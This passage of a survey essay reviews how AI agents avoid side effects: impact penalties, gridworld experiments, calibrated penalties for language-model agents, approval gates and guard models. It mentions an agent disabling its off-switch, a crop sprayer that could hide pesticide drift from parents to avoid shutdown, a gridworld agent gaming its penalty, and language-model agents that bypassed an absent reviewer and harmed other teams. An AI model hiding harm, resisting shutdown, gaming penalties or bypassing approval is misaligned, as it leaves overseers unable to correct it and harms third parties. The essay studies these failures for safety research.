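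Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent m auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its own abilities. If Vᵢ(x) is the most it could earn from state x by pursuing goal i, the deviation in Krakovna and colleagues' notation is:

d(s; b) = (1/m) Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

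The method relies on damage interfering with many goals at once. If a factory robot spills paint, for example, every goal that needs a clean floor becomes harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

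### One choice, with and without the vase

Suppose a robot can get a reward of 5 by taking a direct route that breaks a vase, or 4 by taking a harmless detour. It has one auxiliary goal, delivering objects around the room, and breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of that goal from 10 to 4. If the penalty is half of that loss, the direct route scores 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, which is less than the detour's 4.

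If the vase is removed from the robot's representation of the room, the robot calculates the same attainable value whether or not the vase breaks. The penalty is therefore zero, and the direct route scores higher, 5 to 4. Increasing the penalty's weight changes nothing, because the weight is multiplied by zero.

The penalty can return if the damage affects something else the robot represents. For instance, water from the vase might make the floor too slippery for some deliveries.

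| What the robot represents | Drop in attainable value | Direct route nets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase | 6 | 2 | Detour |
| Neither the vase nor the water | 0 | 5 | Direct route |
| Only the water, which disrupts many deliveries | 3 | 3.5 | Detour |
| Only the water, which disrupts a few deliveries | 1 | 4.5 | Direct route |

With these numbers, an indirect trace protects the vase only if it lowers the attainable value by more than 2 and the robot predicts the trace before acting. A robot does better if it knows there may be a vase. If it thinks the chance is p, the direct route nets 5 − 3p on average, so it takes the detour whenever p is above one third.

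The children's illness could also affect the sprayer indirectly. If their parents complained, the farmer might switch the sprayer off, and it could no longer pursue any goal. A sprayer that predicted this would have a reason to stay away from the hedge. But it could reduce the penalty just as well by hiding the drift from the parents, because it would be avoiding the complaint, not the illness.

The result also depends on how the designer scales the penalty. Turner and colleagues usually divide the change by the total attainable value under the baseline, which is 10 here. With the same weight of 0.5, the direct route would then net 4.7 and outscore the detour, even though the robot represents the vase. The detour would score higher only if the weight exceeded about 1.7.

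### Early results in simulated worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues found that a poor baseline can cause new problems. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away before the diner can eat it.

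Another baseline is the world if the agent had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized. The agent can therefore collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which stops the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, provided the agent also predicts delayed effects.

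Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, on five tasks. In each, the agent could cause a different side effect: pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Their method avoided all five, while an earlier version of relative reachability avoided three and an agent with no penalty avoided two. They expected relative reachability to do as well as their method if it used the same baseline and counted gains. They chose their method's auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

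These results show that a designer doesn't always have to name a harm to prevent it. However, the agents used to compare the two methods had perfect models of their worlds, and the state included the person. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few auxiliary goals related to the task would also make an agent cautious in partially observable worlds. That could work if the agent's observations contained some information about the damage, but the downward camera's pictures contain none about the children.

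### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation for language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They have several overseers score each action instead of calculating what an agent could still achieve. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with annotated ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. After each step, the system adjusted the weight of the penalty:

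new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

The loss is the number of avoidable violations in the action just taken, the target is the rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Each figure comes from ten games whose rewards varied widely, so the differences in reward may be due to chance.

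Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below, but this guarantee covers only losses that the system observes. If nobody detects a harm, the system records a loss of zero and lowers the weight. With the experiment's settings and a 10% target, the weight falls by 0.01 after every step without a recorded violation. It would fall from 0.57, the average peak in those games, to zero after 57 such steps. A sprayer with this controller would become less cautious each morning that it harmed the children without anyone noticing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that information about losses often arrives late, rarely or from an unreliable judge, and that their method is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

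### Protecting other people's options

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) objects that earlier impact measures consider only the agent's own future abilities. A robot that can climb stairs loses nothing by leaving boxes on a wheelchair ramp, but a person who needs the ramp can no longer get in. Likewise, a child's asthma doesn't limit what a sprayer can do the next day.

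Their alternative rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state from which others can do well. When the agent finishes its task in state s_end, it receives:

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s_end)

Each V is one possible account of how well someone will do from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that it is correct. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others, and γ discounts the future. In other versions, the agent considers the worst possible V, or counts only losses so that it has no reason to do favours. The designer can also give each person a separate coefficient.

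In one gridworld, two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. The acting agent, whose own coefficient is 1, learns what to do with the key, while the other follows a fixed plan.

| Weight on the other agent | Acting agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

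If the acting agent gives almost no weight to the other agent, it leaves with the key. Returning the key makes the acting agent worse off by 1 and the other better off by 90, so even a very small weight is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, which doesn't improve the total.

An agent that gives too much weight to one person's interests can harm someone else. In another gridworld, the agent avoids walking through a garden when it gives the owner's interests a small weight. When that weight is ten times as large, the agent builds a fence, at a penalty of 50, and a third agent then has to take a longer route.

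The method needs a reasonable estimate of how different outcomes would affect others, but it doesn't need a list of everyone in the world or of what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to get this estimate. They also note that agents may measure rewards on very different scales, which makes the coefficients difficult to set.

V also depends only on what the agent represents. If the sprayer's final state doesn't include the dose or the children, V is the same whether or not the children are ill. A designer who knows about the school could still lower V whenever the sprayer treats the last strip in a strong wind. That would protect the children even though the sprayer doesn't detect them, but the sprayer would also stop on windy mornings when nobody was there.

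### Bringing in outside knowledge

The agent can't work out for itself what the designer knows about the school. Other methods supply such information while the agent is working, or have someone else check its actions. The table shows which of the five steps each method can repair.

| Method | Steps it can repair | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when the objective is uncertain | Recognition, and sensing if the question is about facts | People's time and delay |
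| Feedback from affected people | Recognition, and prediction if the agent can observe warning signs | Harm before the agent learns, and the work of reporting it |
| Extra sensors | Sensing | Equipment, false alarms and loss of privacy |
| Declared tool effects | Prediction | Accurate descriptions of every tool |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Recognition and weighing | Delay, and dependence on what the approver knows |
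| A guard model | Representation, prediction and recognition, plus weighing if it can block actions | Extra computation and false alarms |

An agent gains from asking what people want only if it is uncertain of its objective. Suppose a sprayer can save time by driving over a strip of wildflowers, and it estimates a 20% chance that the farmer wants to keep them. The penalty is 40 for destroying flowers he wants, 10 for going around them, and 1 for asking. Driving over them has an average penalty of 8, while asking first has an average penalty of 3, because the sprayer then goes around only if he wants them. With these penalties, asking is the best plan whenever the chance is between about 3% and 90%.

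Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two ways to build in this uncertainty. In a 2017 design by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, the agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings. In a 2018 design by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent is uncertain whether it may change particular features of the world. Both designs help when the agent's model includes the flowers but not whether they matter. If the model doesn't include the possibility of someone behind the hedge, the sprayer won't ask about them, and a farmer who doesn't know about the children can't give a useful answer.

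People who have been harmed can sometimes give an agent feedback about what its sensors miss. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a method in which an agent that may be unable to observe a side effect learns about it only through penalties that reflect its severity. The agent then plans to reduce these penalties, but may give up only a fixed amount of its main reward to do so. For example, a sprayer that can cover 100 hectares and may give up 5 will avoid a 3-hectare strip that draws complaints. If avoiding the harm means leaving 8 hectares unsprayed, the sprayer will keep causing at least some of it, however serious the harm is. They therefore say that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

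They also warn that feedback may be biased or late, and that giving it can take a lot of attention. Delay is the most serious problem for the children, because the sprayer gets feedback only after they have breathed in pesticide. Their parents also have to connect the illness with the sprayer.

**Sensors.** A side camera or a heat sensor could detect people behind the hedge, but it wouldn't fix any of the later steps. A camera pointed at the hedge all day may also record the children, which could harm them if privacy is part of well-being. A sensor that reports only whether someone is there would be less intrusive.

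**Declared effects.** Software tools can come with descriptions of what they do. Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools into those that only calculate, those that read data, those that make correctable changes, and destructive ones, whose effects nobody can undo. They classify tools by their consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it. Each tool's description also lists the records it reads and changes. A program can then check from a log whether the agent got confirmation before every destructive call, without relying on the judgment of a human or another model.

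These effect labels are easy to write, but they describe the tool, not the situation in which it is used. "Open the nozzles" would have the same label whether or not children were downwind. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 registered tools, which found that effect labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. In their own tests, adding the labels to tool descriptions had only a small effect on whether small models asked for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools. Designers probably need to combine the labels with an enforced rule.

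Sometimes the tool itself can prevent the harm. Agents often repeat an action, such as a payment, when they are unsure whether the first attempt worked. Kovalenko and Redchych cite research in which giving each request an identifier, so the service could recognise duplicates, reduced repeated changes from 28% to 4%. The identifier protects the person paying even if the agent never notices its mistake.

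### When the approver is missing

Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions lets them weigh the harm even if the agent wouldn't. This works only if the approver knows about the harm and the agent can't get around the requirement. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested what happens when the approver is unavailable.

In one example, Alice and Bob are language-model agents working on separate tasks in the same software project. Alice needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns, and she is supposed to request it from a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob can make the change without breaking his own access rules. The change helps Alice but breaks a service owned by Dave, who is not part of the conversation. By default, neither agent knows about the harm to absent teams, and their rewards do not include it.

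Across four models, agents bypassed the reviewer to do such favours in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark, FavorBench. Nobody had told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it. In some tasks, one way of helping harms an absent team and another does not. On these tasks, 43.7% of completed favours caused harm. The results show that an approval process can fail without any agent intending harm, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because FavorBench deliberately creates opportunities for harm.

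Choudhury and colleagues also consider a rule that bars an agent from changing anything outside its own task. They prove that the rule prevents all harm to others if the reviewer approves only harmless changes and changes within an agent's own task never hurt anyone. The agent doesn't have to perceive the people it might harm, but the rule also blocks harmless favours. They propose a looser rule that would allow a favour after a reliable safety check, but they did not test it.

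The sprayer fails the condition about its own task, because the drift comes from the spraying it was told to do. A comparable rule could ban spraying within 20 metres of the hedge in any noticeable wind, but this would leave the strip untreated on many mornings when spraying would have done no harm. Someone would also have to foresee the danger to write the rule.

### A second model that checks for hazards

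A guard model checks another agent's proposed actions, so the agent can concentrate on its task. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents one for household robots. Given a picture and a proposed action, the model judges whether the action is risky, classifies the risk and describes the hazard. For example, watering a plant is dangerous if a power strip is underneath it, but moving the power strip first is not.

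The researchers trained two small versions on 15,100 pairs of pictures and actions. Many pairs differed only in the action or in whether the hazard was present, so the models couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous objects. The researchers then tested them on 329 new cases with photographs from homes, laboratories and other real places.

The larger version of EMBGuard judged 54.3% of these cases correctly, up from 47.3% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 58.4%. On a smaller balanced sample, where guessing would give about 50%, both versions scored 50.5% and people scored 85.6%. None of these models is accurate enough to protect anyone reliably, although Choi and colleagues emphasise that their small models are competitive with much larger ones. The larger models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

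False alarms are a large part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of the harmless cases risky. At that rate, a robot that took 20 similar harmless actions would get about 17 warnings, and its owner might reasonably switch the guard off. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard gives fewer false alarms, and it checks an action in less than a second.

A warning is also much more useful if it identifies the right danger. In a simulated home, the researchers gave the guards' outputs to other models, which chose a precaution. These models chose the same precaution as people 90.4% of the time when the guard correctly identified both the type of risk and the hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong. On the balanced sample of photographs, the larger EMBGuard named the right hazard in 27.1% of the risky cases it recognised as risky, compared with 63.6% for people.

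Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guard assumes the picture shows every relevant hazard, so it would miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. If the guard and the agent share a camera, they also share its blind spots. A guard for the sprayer would need its own view of the hedge, or other information such as the school timetable.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat people other than the user. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from third parties, who can't give Claude instructions but whose interests should still count. If Claude controlled the sprayer, the farmer would be a principal and the children would be third parties, so Claude would have to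 consider the children's health even if the farmer didn't care about it.

The constitution says that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to, and that it should weigh the costs and benefits when the harm is less serious. It generally favors good judgement over fixed rules, and says Claude should be "intuitively sensitive to a wide variety of considerations", which is close to what philosophers mean by moral sensitivity. But it also warns against excessive caution, such as refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm or asking more questions than a simple task needs. This limits how far Claude should rely on asking for approval.

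OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask questions where appropriate, and control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should be "carefully controlling real-world side effects" when they fill in details that an instruction leaves out. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to users "or others" among the company's aims.

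Such guidance can help a model recognise and weigh harms by making clear that other people matter even when the task doesn't mention them. It may also prompt the model to predict more consequences, as reminders and moral briefings sometimes did in tests. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Even a model that follows the guidance as it understands it can cause harm if it doesn't realise what its action will do. For example, a rule against severe harm would have stopped Claude Fable 5.2 from leaving medicine beside a baby only if the model had considered that the baby might swallow it.
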